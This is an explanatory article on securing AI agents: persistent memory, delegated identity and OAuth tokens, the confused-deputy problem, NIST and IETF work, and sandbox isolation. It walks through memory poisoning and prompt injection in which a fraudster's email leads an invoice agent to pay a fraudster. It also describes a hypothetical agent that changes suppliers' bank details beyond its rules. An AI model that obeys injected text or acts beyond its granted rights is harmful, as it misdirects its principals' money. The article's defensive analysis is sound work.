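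A new harness can restore only what the log recorded. If the accounting system accepted a payment and the old harness crashed before recording the reply, the log would show a request without a result, and the new harness would have to query the accounting system to find out whether the payment went through. Recent changes to files in the sandbox may also be lost. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) explains that the service saves a checkpoint of the container when a session goes idle, so the checkpoint presumably wouldn't include changes the agent made just before a crash.

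The separation also made the service faster, because a session no longer has to wait for a container that it may never use. The median wait for the first piece of a response fell by roughly 60%, and the wait at the 95th percentile fell by over 90%. The separation also lets Anthropic change the harness as models improve. Anthropic had added context resets to its harness because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks early as it neared its context limit. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so the resets became useless.

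The model doesn't automatically remember everything in a lasting log. The Japanese technology site @IT reports in *「AIエージェント基盤の構築は色々大変」 Claude Managed Agentsはどう進化しているのか* (2026) that each new session of Managed Agents starts with a fresh context by default. What the agent built up in one session is unavailable in the next unless the developer adds a memory store, a set of text files that later sessions can read. A scheduled process called "dreaming" can review old sessions and reorganise these memories. According to @IT, developers can let the changes take effect automatically or have a person check them first.

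### Ten thousand agents at 8 a.m.

Hibernation saves the most resources when agents wake at different times. Cloudflare gives the example of 10,000 agents that are each active 1% of the time. Hibernation cuts the number running at once from 10,000 to an average of 100.

If the agents wake at random and independently of each other, the number active at any moment stays close to the average of 100. The standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10, so more than 130 agents would rarely be active at once.

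But people don't choose times at random. If every owner schedules a morning report for 8 a.m., all 10,000 agents can be active at once, a peak 100 times the daily average of 100. If each agent does all its work in one daily run, that run lasts 14.4 minutes (1% of a day). Spreading the start times evenly between 8 and 9 a.m. would then reduce the peak to 10,000 × 14.4/60 = 2,400, and spreading them over four hours would reduce it to 600.

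Cloudflare adds capacity automatically, but the agents also need a model and perhaps an accounting system, and those services may have limits that make some runs wait or fail at busy times. An owner who doesn't need the report at exactly 8 a.m. can avoid much of this by choosing a less common time, such as 7:23.

### How old information can authorise new actions

*Always-On Agents* argues that once saved information affects later runs, an agent's safety can't be judged from the current prompt and tool permissions alone, because the cause of a bad action may be in a session from months ago. If an agent forgets everything after each run, it should behave acceptably as long as the prompt contains nothing harmful and the agent is allowed to make the current tool calls.

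What an agent keeps between runs can widen its scope even if nobody gives it a new tool or permission. A saved password might still work long after the user meant to withdraw access. The agent might keep repeating a procedure that worked once and do damage when circumstances change. It might also use an old summary instead of newer evidence because the summary matches its search better. Permissions can also grow gradually. In one example from *Always-On Agents*, a user's preference for a fast checkout builds up over many conversations until the agent stops asking for confirmation before it buys something.

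In these cases the information has become stale or has spread beyond its original purpose, but someone can also corrupt it deliberately. Suppose a fraudster emails the wholesaler in March, claiming that the bookkeeper has agreed to accept invoices without an order number. The invoice agent saves the claim as a fact without recording its source. Blocking the fraudster's address in April won't remove the note, so the agent could still accept an invoice without an order number from a new address in June. Checking the June email for suspicious instructions might find nothing, because the harmful text is already in the agent's memory.

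*Always-On Agents* recommends keeping new records in quarantine until a check confirms that their source is trustworthy and that somebody with current authority vouches for them. The fraudster's claim would remain unconfirmed until the bookkeeper saw it. Such checks would interrupt her more often, but it seems reasonable to require them for any record that changes how the agent handles money.

### A rule from March

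A saved rule can cause trouble even without fraud. Suppose a packaging supplier introduces a temporary fuel surcharge in March, and the bookkeeper tells the agent to accept its invoices at up to 10% above the order price until the end of May. The model saves a note that omits the end date, "packaging supplier: accept up to 10% over order price". In June, the supplier sends an invoice for £1,080 against an order for £1,000. The agent follows the note and drafts a payment for the full amount. If the bookkeeper releases it without looking closely, the firm pays £80 too much.

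*Always-On Agents* sets out six axes for examining a saved record like this one. ("Scope" here refers to one record, not to everything the agent can do.)

| Axis | Question about the record | Answer for the bookkeeper's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who or what allows it to influence an action? | The bookkeeper, until the end of May |
| Scope | Which users, tasks, tools and times does it cover? | Price differences on one supplier's invoices |
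| Mutability | Can it change, expire or be replaced? | It expires on 31 May, and the bookkeeper can replace it earlier |
| Provenance | Where did it come from, and what has changed it since? | The bookkeeper's message in March, which the model shortened |
| Recoverability | Can anyone find and undo what it caused? | Only if each payment has a link to the rule |
| Actionability | Is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act? | A policy |

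The saved note includes the supplier and the 10% limit but almost none of the rest. *Always-On Agents* acknowledges that the axes overlap. For example, the fact that the rule came from the bookkeeper is evidence that it had authority.

*Always-On Agents* also proposes five invariants, conditions that should hold however the records change. Authority monotonicity means that a record can influence an action only while a current permission covers it, and a lapsed permission can't silently return. The June payment broke this condition. Scope non-expansion means that no change may quietly make a record apply more widely. The model broke this one in March, when it dropped the end date and turned a temporary rule into a permanent one. It also broke provenance preservation, which requires a shortened record to keep enough information about its source for someone to check and correct it.

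The other two conditions matter once the bookkeeper discovers the mistake. Deletion propagation means that deleting a record also removes it from summaries, search indexes and other copies. If she deletes the note but leaves the March session in the log, a process such as dreaming, which builds memories from old sessions, might write the rule back. The full log that helps an agent recover from a crash can therefore make deletion harder. *Always-On Agents* found the same conflict in research on tamper-proof records, which help with audits but can make real deletion impossible.

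Rollback traceability means that every action has a link to the records that justified it. The bookkeeper needs the date of each decision as well as a list of the payments that used the rule, because the payments for April and May were correct. Even with this information, the agent can't reverse a payment that has reached the supplier's bank. It can only ask for a refund or deduct the £80 from the next bill.

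An agent that kept nothing between runs would satisfy all five conditions automatically, but it would have no record of which invoices it had already handled. A simpler remedy for the March rule is to save the end date in its own field and have ordinary code check it before the rule reaches the model. This works only when the bookkeeper knows the date in advance. A contract that ends unexpectedly needs another safeguard, such as asking the bookkeeper to reconfirm any payment rule more than three months old. The bookkeeper might start approving these requests without reading them, so it would be best to limit them to rules that can move money.

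### What researchers have studied

*Always-On Agents* classifies 435 works, mostly from 2023 to 2026, by what each did with persistent state. It counts 269 works on retrieving information and 200 on writing it, but only 88 on auditing how agents had used it, 66 on forgetting and 27 on rollback. Authority was the least common of the paper's six axes, with 72 works. None of the 435 works reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required.

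The counts depend on what the researchers searched for and how they labelled it, so they aren't a census. But most of the searches looked for work on subjects such as authority, deletion and rollback, which should have made the gap look smaller. A second person labelled a sample of 236 works and agreed fairly well with the first (0.82 for the stages and 0.74 for the axes). The rollback figure also combines different abilities. Restoring an old note is much easier than recovering a payment, so probably far fewer than 27 works help with recovering payments.

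Rollback may be rare because most agents don't need it. A user can just replace a wrong saved preference, and an assistant with one trusted user may not need elaborate permissions. *Always-On Agents* accepts this argument for disposable information, but the argument is much less convincing for an agent that keeps passwords or payment rules.

### A pilot test of memory systems

*Always-On Agents* includes a small test called AOEP-v0, which checks what happens to a system's records when a user deletes something, withdraws a permission or disagrees with a colleague, or when an untrusted source supplies instructions. Most memory tests instead check whether the system gives the right answer.

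The researchers gave seven systems a series of events, one at a time, in nine patterns. One pattern included a restart followed by a duplicate write, a conflicting change from a colleague and a request for deletion. They removed any field that revealed the expected outcome and then asked neutral questions about what each system had stored. They scored the systems using fixed rules, not another language model.

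One score covered 15 duties that a system had to perform, such as recording a deletion or blocking a task whose permission had lapsed. Another covered 41 checks that forbidden information hadn't leaked. A combined score would have rewarded a system that stored nothing, because it would have had nothing to leak.

| System | Duties met (of 15) | Leak checks passed (of 41) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference system with the test's rules built in | 15 | 41 |
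| No memory | 0 | 41 |
| Stored text, retrieved by recency | 7 | 40 |
| All events in the prompt | 7 | 40 |
| Stored text, retrieved by similarity | 7 | 40 |
| Short facts extracted from events, in the style of Mem0 | 4 | 38 |
| Mem0, a memory package | 3 | 36 |

The three systems that stored the original text did equally well, so the retrieval method doesn't seem to have been the problem. They could usually tell that a user had deleted something, because the text said so. But they failed to report the current version of a permission after someone withdrew it, point out a conflict or log a rollback. The systems that extracted short facts did worse, and the Mem0 set-up also leaked a deleted billing address and an address that an attacker had supplied. The shortened note about the fuel surcharge lost its end date in much the same way.

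The gap persisted in further tests. With all the events in the prompt, three of four models met seven duties and the other met four. Five repetitions with random sampling gave scores from six to eight. The researchers also wrote three longer episodes based on realistic tasks, such as a customer refund and a shared dinner bill. In these episodes, the reference system met all nine duties, the systems with stored text met four, and the one that extracted facts in Mem0's style met two.

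All four models were small (3 to 8 billion parameters), and the main results came from one with 7 billion. A much stronger model with every event in its prompt might work out the current permissions. The reference system's perfect score means little on its own, because the researchers built the system around the rules of the test. The score shows that a system can meet the duties, but not that it would be practical for a firm to use.

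The pilot can't show why the extracted facts did so badly, either. The tested set-ups had no separate fields for the version of a permission, a list of deletions or the trustworthiness of a source. The researchers say the next step is to add those fields and repeat the same nine patterns. If the scores rose sharply, developers could keep their existing memory systems and store more information with each fact. If they didn't, the extraction might be discarding information the extra fields can't restore.

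## Acting on behalf of a user or an organisation

The invoice agent's credential determines what the agent can do in the mail service and the accounting system, and whose name appears in their logs. The wholesaler could let the agent use the bookkeeper's login, or give it its own identity and have the bookkeeper delegate some of her rights to it. The agent could also have its own identity and act for the firm rather than for a particular user.

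### Whose account the agent uses

An agent that logs in as the bookkeeper has all her rights, including the right to change suppliers' bank details. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned about this in *Back to the Future* in August 2026, saying that people had quickly got into the habit of giving agents their personal and work credentials. An agent that runs under someone's user account on their own computer has the same excessive access.

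The logs are also misleading because they attribute the agent's actions to the bookkeeper. The FedScoop opinion piece *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that such a log can't show whether the employee started the action, an agent acted for her, or the agent took an unexpected route to finish a task. When the bookkeeper leaves, closing her account stops the agent. If the firm keeps the account open so that suppliers still get paid, her password will still work after she has left.

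With a delegated identity, the agent has its own account, and the bookkeeper grants it some of her rights, such as reading invoices and drafting payments. A good log then records both the agent and the bookkeeper, for example as "invoice agent, for the bookkeeper". Her grant should end when she leaves, and the agent should stop until a colleague makes a new grant.

This only works if the firm removes identities and credentials that are no longer needed. The Kantara Initiative, an identity industry group, lists dormant credentials and identities that outlive their agents as risks, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. It also lists "identity drift", in which an agent gains new abilities while its level of authorisation stays the same.

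An agent with an organisational identity gets its rights directly from the firm. This suits invoice handling because invoices arrive whether or not the bookkeeper is at work, and the agent keeps running after she leaves. But no person's name appears in the log, so the firm has to record who is responsible for the agent.

*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with no such sponsor. A team in a hurry runs it on an existing service account (an account for programs instead of people) with broad purchasing rights. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that broke the company's rules. The agent has also changed suppliers' bank details during a data "fix", and the finance system approved the changes automatically. The staff have chat traces, bits of prompts and tool logs, but none of these alone explains clearly what happened. The example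 is invented, so it can't show how common the problem is, but it shows that keeping an agent off a person's account achieves little if the replacement account has far more rights than the agent needs.

| Arrangement | What the agent can do | What the log shows | When the bookkeeper leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper's own login | Everything she can do | Only the bookkeeper | The agent stops, or her account stays open |
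| Own identity, rights delegated by her | What she granted | The agent and the bookkeeper | Her grant should end |
| Own identity, acting for the firm | What the firm granted | The agent, but no person | The agent continues and may need a new sponsor |

A firm can combine these. The wholesaler would probably do best to let the agent draft payments under an organisational identity and have the bookkeeper release them under her own login. The log would then show who did which part.

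### How a delegated token works

OAuth, a standard that many online services support, lets a person delegate rights to a program without sharing a password. The program receives a token, a string of characters that it presents with each request. An OAuth scope is a single permission, such as "read invoices", and is much narrower than an agent's operating scope.

The bookkeeper could connect the agent to the accounting system as follows.

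1. The harness sends her browser to the accounting system's login page, along with the agent's identifier and the scopes it needs, here "read invoices" and "draft payments".
2. She logs in and sees a consent page with those scopes. The agent never receives her password.
3. If she agrees, the accounting system sends her browser back to the agent's web address with a code that works once and soon expires.
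4. The harness sends the code directly to the accounting system and proves that it is the program that asked for it. In return it gets an access token and often a refresh token.
5. The harness attaches the access token to each request. The accounting system checks that the token is valid and covers the action, so it would refuse a request to release a payment.
6. The access token expires after perhaps an hour. The harness uses the refresh token to get another, and the bookkeeper doesn't have to do anything.

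One consent can therefore keep the agent working for months, until the refresh token expires or somebody revokes it. The access token's short life limits the damage if it is stolen. If a thief copies a one-hour token at a random moment, it will work for another 30 minutes on average. A thief who can also use the refresh token can keep access for much longer, which is a good reason to keep both tokens outside the sandbox.

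Many developers give an agent an API key, a fixed password for a program. NIST accepts that this is often the fastest way to get an agent working, but anyone who has the key can use it, it usually gives broad access, and people often leave it in configuration files and logs. An ordinary access token also works for anyone who holds it. An extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession links the token to a cryptographic key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

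An agent acting for an organisation can use OAuth's "client credentials" procedure, in which it proves its own identity and receives a token in its own name. An administrator chooses the scopes in advance, so the agent doesn't need a consent page.

### Recording both the bookkeeper and the agent

An agent often needs to move from one service to another. RFC 8693, a 2020 standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes how a program can exchange one token for another that suits the next service.

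If the invoice agent needs to use a separate payments service, the harness can request a new token from an authorisation server, the program that issues tokens. The harness sends a "subject token" that represents the bookkeeper and an "actor token" that represents the agent, along with the name of the payments service and the scopes needed. The server checks the request and returns a token with the bookkeeper in the subject field and the agent in the actor field, so the payments service can log both.

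The actor token is optional, however. Without it, the new token may identify only the bookkeeper, so the receiving service can't distinguish the agent from her. RFC 8693 calls this impersonation. A firm could use token exchange everywhere and still have logs that list all the agent's work under the bookkeeper's name.

A second agent can exchange the token again. The new token then names the second agent as the current actor and can list the invoice agent as an earlier one. But under RFC 8693, earlier actors are listed for information only, and services must not use them in access decisions. Listing them doesn't limit what the second agent can do, so the authorisation server has to reduce the scopes at each exchange.

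### The intersection rule

An agent should be able to take an action only if four sets of rights all include it: the principal's rights (P), the rights in the grant (G), the agent's own policy (A) and the receiving system's policy (R). In the notation of set theory,

effective rights = P ∩ G ∩ A ∩ R

Suppose a firm's bookkeeper has delegated rights to an invoice agent. The harness enforces the agent's policy, a set of limits that includes a maximum of £5,000 per payment. Someone at the firm also chose an overly broad scope, "read all records", when setting up these rights.

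| Action | Bookkeeper's rights | Grant | Agent's policy | Accounting system's policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a supplier's record | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Draft a payment of £800 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read payroll records | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Release a payment | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Draft a payment of £8,000 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
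| Change bank details alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, needs two people | Refused |

Each of the four refused actions fails a different check, so leaving out any one check would allow one of those actions. If the accounting system checked only the token's scopes and not the bookkeeper's rights, the agent could read payroll records that she can't open herself. An instruction in the prompt to stay below £5,000 wouldn't count as the agent's policy.

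The rule protects less when an agent acts for an organisation. The agent's principal is then the firm, which has a right to everything in its own accounts, so P blocks nothing in the table and the payroll records become available. The firm has to make up for this with a narrower grant.

The same rule applies when the invoice agent calls a second agent. Suppose the second agent checks suppliers' details, and the purchasing manager also uses it to edit supplier records. The invoice agent asks it to compare the bank account on an invoice with the one on file, and grants it permission only to read that supplier's record. For this job, the second agent can do only what the invoice agent's effective rights, the new grant, the second agent's policy and the receiving system's policy all allow, which is to read the record. It can't edit the record, although it can for the purchasing manager, and it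 can't draft payments, although the invoice agent can.

A strict intersection, which limits a called agent to the rights it shares with its caller, can block useful work. For example, the second agent might be the only one that can ask the bank whether an account number matches a supplier's name. It would lose that right whenever the invoice agent called it, because the invoice agent doesn't have the right. The firm can solve this by giving the invoice agent a separate right to request a name check that returns only "match" or "no match".

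The rule is hard to enforce across several agents. IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), an individual proposal and not an adopted standard, recommends that each step only be able to narrow authority. With most existing tokens, the issuer fixes the scopes at the start, and a service several steps later can't verify from the token that nobody widened them, so it has to trust the issuer's policy. If the second agent belonged to a credit-checking company, that company would also have to judge authority issued by the wholesaler, probably without any prior agreement.

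A single old system can break the chain. When engineers discussed an IETF proposal on auditing agents in May 2026, Sweeney (2026) asked for guidance on steps that use cookies or API keys instead of OAuth. If the wholesaler's accounting system accepted only one API key, every agent would send the same key, and the system could not use it to tell which agent had made a request.

NIST mentions two standards efforts that could help. Rich Authorization Requests allow more detailed permissions than ordinary scopes, so a grant could be limited to drafting payments to one supplier up to a set amount. Transaction Tokens would carry information about the original authorisation from one agent to the next, so each service can check that the authority has narrowed.

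### The confused deputy

A program can have exactly the rights it needs and still use them for the wrong person. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes an early case at Tymshare, which sold computer time. Tymshare had a compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for its debugging information.

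One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let the compiler overwrite the billing data. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the user and the system, and used the system's authority to carry out the user's request.

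Hardy's remedy was capabilities, each of which both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and could not have provided one for the billing file. The compiler would have used its own capability only for the statistics. Better identification wouldn't have helped, since the operating system already knew that the request came from the compiler.

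The invoice agent is in a similar position when a fraudster emails it a false invoice. The agent has the right to draft payments from the firm's account, which the fraudster lacks. A prompt injection in the email might cause the model to use that right on the fraudster's behalf, and the accounting system would accept the request as valid because it came from an authorised agent. The agent is harder to fix than Tymshare's compiler was. A programmer can change how a compiler handles file names, but nobody can yet guarantee that a language model will never treat text in an email as an instruction.

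The harness can apply Hardy's idea by tying each run's rights to the event that started it. If an email appears to come from the packaging supplier, the agent would receive a right to draft payments only against that supplier's open orders and only to the bank account on file. A fraudster could still waste the bookkeeper's time with a false invoice, but the agent couldn't draft a payment to the fraudster's account.

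### When the principal is absent

When an agent runs at 2 a.m. for a bookkeeper who is asleep, its harness can't ask her anything and has only the permissions she gave earlier. A refresh token issued in March still works in October, and it doesn't show the accounting system that she is asleep or has moved to a different job in the firm. The token can remain valid after the reason for issuing it has gone, just as an agent's saved notes can list permissions that are out of date.

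When an event triggers a run, the sender may have no authority over the agent. A supplier's email starts the run, but the supplier has no rights in the wholesaler's accounting system. If the harness treated the supplier as the principal, the intersection rule would leave the agent with no rights, so it couldn't draft anything. If the harness instead let the supplier's instructions use the wholesaler's rights, any supplier could direct the wholesaler's payments. The wholesaler must therefore remain the principal, and the harness should treat the email only as evidence of what the wholesaler might owe.

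It would also help to issue a new short-lived token for each run and log it with the event's identifier. Someone investigating a payment in December could then find the email that led to it. A single year-long token would show only that the agent had permission in general.

The absent principal also needs to have given a clear grant. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports on a November 2026 webinar in which Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank listed what every grant should record. It should name the principal, the grantor and the actor. For the invoice agent, the principal would be the firm, the grantor might be its finance director, and the actor would be the agent. The grant should also record the permitted acts and their limits, whether the agent can act alone or only jointly, how long the grant is valid, its current status and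 whether the agent can delegate further. An OAuth consent page usually shows the bookkeeper much less detail.

Eichholtzer also rated how well existing digital infrastructure supports the checks a government service must make on an agent. The rating was strong for authenticating the person who approves an action, partial for establishing on whose behalf the agent acts, and weak for proving that someone may represent a company. The means of confirming that a specific action falls within an agent's authority remains "to be built". A service may therefore be able to identify the wholesaler's bookkeeper but not to confirm that she may commit the firm to anything.

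Asking a person to approve each new step encourages rubber-stamping, which NIST calls consent fatigue. Attackers exploit the same habit by sending login notifications over and over until the victim taps "approve". The agent might also ask the person for a password, which would let it impersonate them. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one alternative, in which a person agrees to a set of actions in advance. This works well for overnight runs, but only for steps that the person foresaw.

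### NIST's concept paper and ten tenets

NIST began collecting views on these problems in February 2026. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. They asked how to handle "on behalf of" delegation, connect an agent's identity to a human's approval and keep tamper-proof logs. They also asked how to set "least privilege", the minimum access a job needs, when nobody can fully predict what an agent will have to do.

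Booth and colleagues considered six standards or groups of standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities. They limited the first stage to agents inside organisations and left out external agents from untrusted sources. The paper wouldn't have covered an unknown supplier's agent that contacted the wholesaler, although such agents may be the hardest to identify.

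NIST received around 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to its digital identity lead Ryan Galluzzo in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026). More respondents favoured extending existing standards to cover agents than creating entirely new ones. NIST decided early on to include consumers' agents.

In its August post, NIST argued that careless use of agents was reviving old security problems. It criticised shared credentials, too many approval requests, long-lived tokens and overly broad access. It recommended that agents have their own identifiers and permissions, bound to the user or system that operates them.

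*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten tenets. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), an agent should have its own accountable identity, separate from the people and systems it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved when the stakes are higher. Organisations should keep an agent's permissions separate from what the agent decides to try, and record its actions in a log that it can't alter.

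According to Biometric Update, defending against a confused deputy attack requires four of these protections together: delegation, least privilege, policy separation and deterministic access decisions. In the invoice example, delegation would record that the agent acts for the firm, and least privilege would prevent it from releasing money. Policy separation would keep the payment rules out of the model's control. Deterministic access decisions would come from ordinary code, which gives the same answer however persuasive the fraudster's email is.

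The tenets are design principles, so their publication doesn't show that a system built on them would stop such attacks. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. It plans to test the tenets in demonstrations and publish a practice guide with example systems, which should give firms something more concrete to copy.

### The IETF meeting in November 2026

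*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a joint session of the groups responsible for OAuth and WIMSE at the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco, where engineers discussed what an agent's identity should refer to. WIMSE is a newer effort on identities for programs that work across several systems. OAuth gives each client program an identifier, but engineers haven't always been clear about whether it identifies a piece of software or one running copy of it.

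If a thousand firms use the same invoice software, a bank can tell from the software's identifier which product made a request, but not which firm's copy. If a copy creates a sub-agent for part of a task, the bank may need to identify the sub-agent, the copy that created it or the firm, or perhaps only to check that the request is validly authorised.

The meeting also included a session on auditing, Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT). Kühlewind (2026) first requested such a session in May, arguing that agents increasingly act for users across many services and make accountability harder. The IETF declined that request in July.

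A related proposal, IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), would let an investigator reconstruct everything from the user's intention to the final action, including each delegation and access decision. In a mailing-list discussion, *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026), Thomas Fossati objected that the proposal overlapped a lot with the existing OAuth and WIMSE work. The concern seems reasonable, since a bank would gain little from two incompatible records of the same delegation.

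### Should agents have to identify themselves?

The best argument for identifying agents is that it helps to determine who is responsible for their actions. Flanagan notes that if an agent exceeds its user's travel budget or buys something the user told it not to, a record of who was involved, what authority they had and what they did would make it easier to decide who should bear the cost. Identification also lets a service block a misbehaving agent without blocking its user, and offer legitimate agents a more efficient way to exchange information.

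The receiving service's log is particularly useful because the agent doesn't write it. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga recommends treating an agent's own account of its actions as a claim rather than evidence. But the service's log can provide independent evidence about an agent only if it records the agent under a distinct identity.

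The main objection is privacy. Services that see the same identifier can combine their records and learn a great deal about the person behind the agent. Flanagan compares a log of visits to airline websites with an instruction to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets the traveller to a job interview without their employer finding out. The instruction reveals the person's health, finances and plans, though no single company needs to know all of these. An audit record of the user's full intention could contain the same details.

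Identifying agents could also help a business protect its profits at the user's expense. An agent that compares prices and ignores advertisements benefits the buyer, but a shop that can recognise such agents might turn them away.

Much of this conflict comes from treating identity and authority as the same thing. Flanagan points out that a service can establish that an agent may do something without knowing who gave it permission. A hotel might need proof that an agent is allowed to spend up to £200, but not the traveller's name until they check in. The agent could use a different identifier with each company, and the user's side could keep the full record in case of a dispute. The wholesaler's bank has much less reason to accept anonymity, because it already knows the firm and must be able to trace payments.

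### What the law says about agents' actions

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, an agent can form a contract, including with another agent, even if no person reviews the contract or knows what the agent is doing at the time. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without review by an individual.

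The Act's official commentary treats an electronic agent as a tool, so the person who uses it is generally responsible for the results. If the wholesaler were an American firm and its agent accepted a supplier's new price overnight, the firm couldn't escape the contract merely because the bookkeeper hadn't read it. The Act, whose drafters were thinking of much simpler programs, is less helpful when an agent ignores its instructions. Biometric Update notes that lawmakers developed the large body of law about delegation for human representatives such as estate agents.

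A user's permission may also not be enough when an agent visits someone else's website. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with an agent that can shop through a customer's Amazon account. Amazon argued that Perplexity had no permission to send the agent there and had disguised it as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that the agent acts for the customer and has the customer's permissions, so it doesn't need to identify itself separately.

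In March 2026, a federal judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, finding that Amazon was likely to show that Comet had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court temporarily paused the order later that month. Because the injunction was preliminary, it didn't settle whether a customer's consent is enough. In terms of the intersection rule, the customer provides the principal's rights and the grant, and the dispute is over how far Amazon's policy can override them.

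## Isolating the computer on which an agent works

The invoice agent sometimes has to run code, for example to extract the figures from a supplier's spreadsheet. If the harness runs that code on the bookkeeper's laptop, the code shares the laptop with her documents, saved passwords and other programs. Local isolation limits which files, running programs and devices the code can access. It helps both when the model makes a mistake, such as deleting the wrong folder, and when a prompt injection or a malicious software package makes the code harmful. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) treats the agent as an adversary in either case, because the damage to the computer is the same.

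### From the user's own account to a separate machine

The stronger the isolation, the less the isolated code shares with the host, the computer it runs on. The most important shared part is usually the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls access to files, memory and devices. Programs make requests to the kernel through system calls, such as a call to open a file.

The weakest arrangement is to run the agent under the bookkeeper's own account on her laptop. Its code can then open, change or delete any file that she can. The harness may ask her to approve each command, but nothing limits what an approved command does to her files.

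The operating system can also restrict a single process (a running program). *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a tool that does this with two Linux features. Landlock limits the folders that a process can read or write, and seccomp blocks selected system calls. A script that reads spreadsheets could have access to the invoice folder but to none of the bookkeeper's other files. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, including a forbidden file read and a permitted one, and all gave the right result. This shows that the rules work as intended, but not that they would withstand a determined attacker. The process still uses the host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel could defeat the restrictions. Wang and Zheng exclude such flaws from their threat model and recommend a small virtual machine for hostile code from many customers.

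A container packages a program with its own files and gives it a separate view of the computer's processes and network. But it shares the host's kernel, and *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) warns that a single kernel vulnerability is enough to break the isolation. An engineer can reduce this risk by blocking more system calls, but then some software stops working. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical installation of Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, needs 224.

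Restricting a process with strict rules may isolate it better than running it in a carelessly configured container. Prasakis considers it an open question how Seatbelt, Apple's system for restricting processes, compares even with a virtual machine.

Google's gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the program and the host. This kernel runs as an ordinary program, without the real kernel's privileges, and handles the isolated program's system calls itself. It still needs the host's kernel for some things, but uses far fewer of its functions. Google Cloud explains that gVisor's designers assume hostile code might take over the substitute kernel, so they gave it no direct access to files. A separate program called Gofer checks and carries out each file operation.

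A virtual machine has its own virtual hardware and its own complete kernel. Amazon built Firecracker, which runs very small virtual machines, for Lambda, a service that runs customers' code in response to events. Code in a Firecracker machine can use every function of the machine's kernel, because Amazon's engineers treat that kernel as untrusted too. The processor's virtualisation hardware and Firecracker together isolate the machine. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of code, while QEMU, an older program for the same job, has over 1.4 million, and a smaller program generally has fewer places for a flaw. The virtual machines on one server still share its processor and memory chips, and the host's kernel still handles their disk and network traffic. Programs on the same processor can sometimes infer each other's data, so Amazon also turns off the feature that lets one processor core run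 two tasks at once.

An agent running on a separate physical machine shares no kernel, processor, memory or disk with the bookkeeper's laptop. The two computers may still share the office network and any online accounts that both are logged in to.

### What the isolation costs

| Arrangement | Start-up time | Extra memory | Main inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's own account | None | None | None until something goes wrong |
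| Process restrictions (Sandlock) | About 5 ms | No second operating system | Someone has to list the folders each tool needs |
| Container (Docker) | About 260 ms | Minimal | Someone has to build and update the package |
| gVisor | About 200 ms | Small and mostly fixed | Some software runs slowly or not at all |
| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | Under 125 ms | Under 5 MB | No graphics processor, and files need copying in |
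| Separate machine | An ordinary boot | A whole computer | Someone has to maintain it |

The start-up times come from different tests, so they don't show that Firecracker starts faster than a container. Wang and Zheng measured Sandlock and Docker on a modest workstation. They didn't measure the gVisor figure themselves, but included it in a comparison of features. Agache and colleagues used a large Amazon server and a kernel without most of the usual drivers. Ubuntu's standard kernel took 900 milliseconds longer in the same set-up.

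How much gVisor slows a program depends on what the program does. gVisor's *Performance Guide* says that pure calculation runs at full speed, since gVisor doesn't interfere with the processor's instructions. A program that makes many system calls, for example by opening thousands of small files, slows down more. According to AWS, Firecracker doesn't support graphics processors or other accelerators, so an agent that had to run its own model on an accelerator would need a different isolation tool.

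Start-up time matters most when the harness creates a new sandbox for every command. For a run with 40 commands, Docker's start-ups would add about 10 seconds and Sandlock's about a quarter of a second. If all 40 commands share one container, Docker adds only a quarter of a second in total. Neither delay would matter to the wholesaler. A service with people waiting can start some virtual machines in advance. The average number it needs is the number it creates per second multiplied by the seconds each takes to start. If Lambda created eight a second and each took 0.125 seconds, it would need an average of one spare.

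Memory matters most to companies that run thousands of sandboxes on a server. Agache and colleagues measured an overhead of about 3 MB for each Firecracker machine and 131 MB for each QEMU machine. A server with a terabyte of memory could hold around 8,000 of Lambda's smallest functions, at 128 MB each. Firecracker would add about 24 GB of overhead, while QEMU would add more than a terabyte. These figures leave out the memory each machine's own kernel uses, which comes out of the 128 MB. A wholesaler with one agent can ignore this overhead, and a spare laptop might be its cheapest form of strong isolation.

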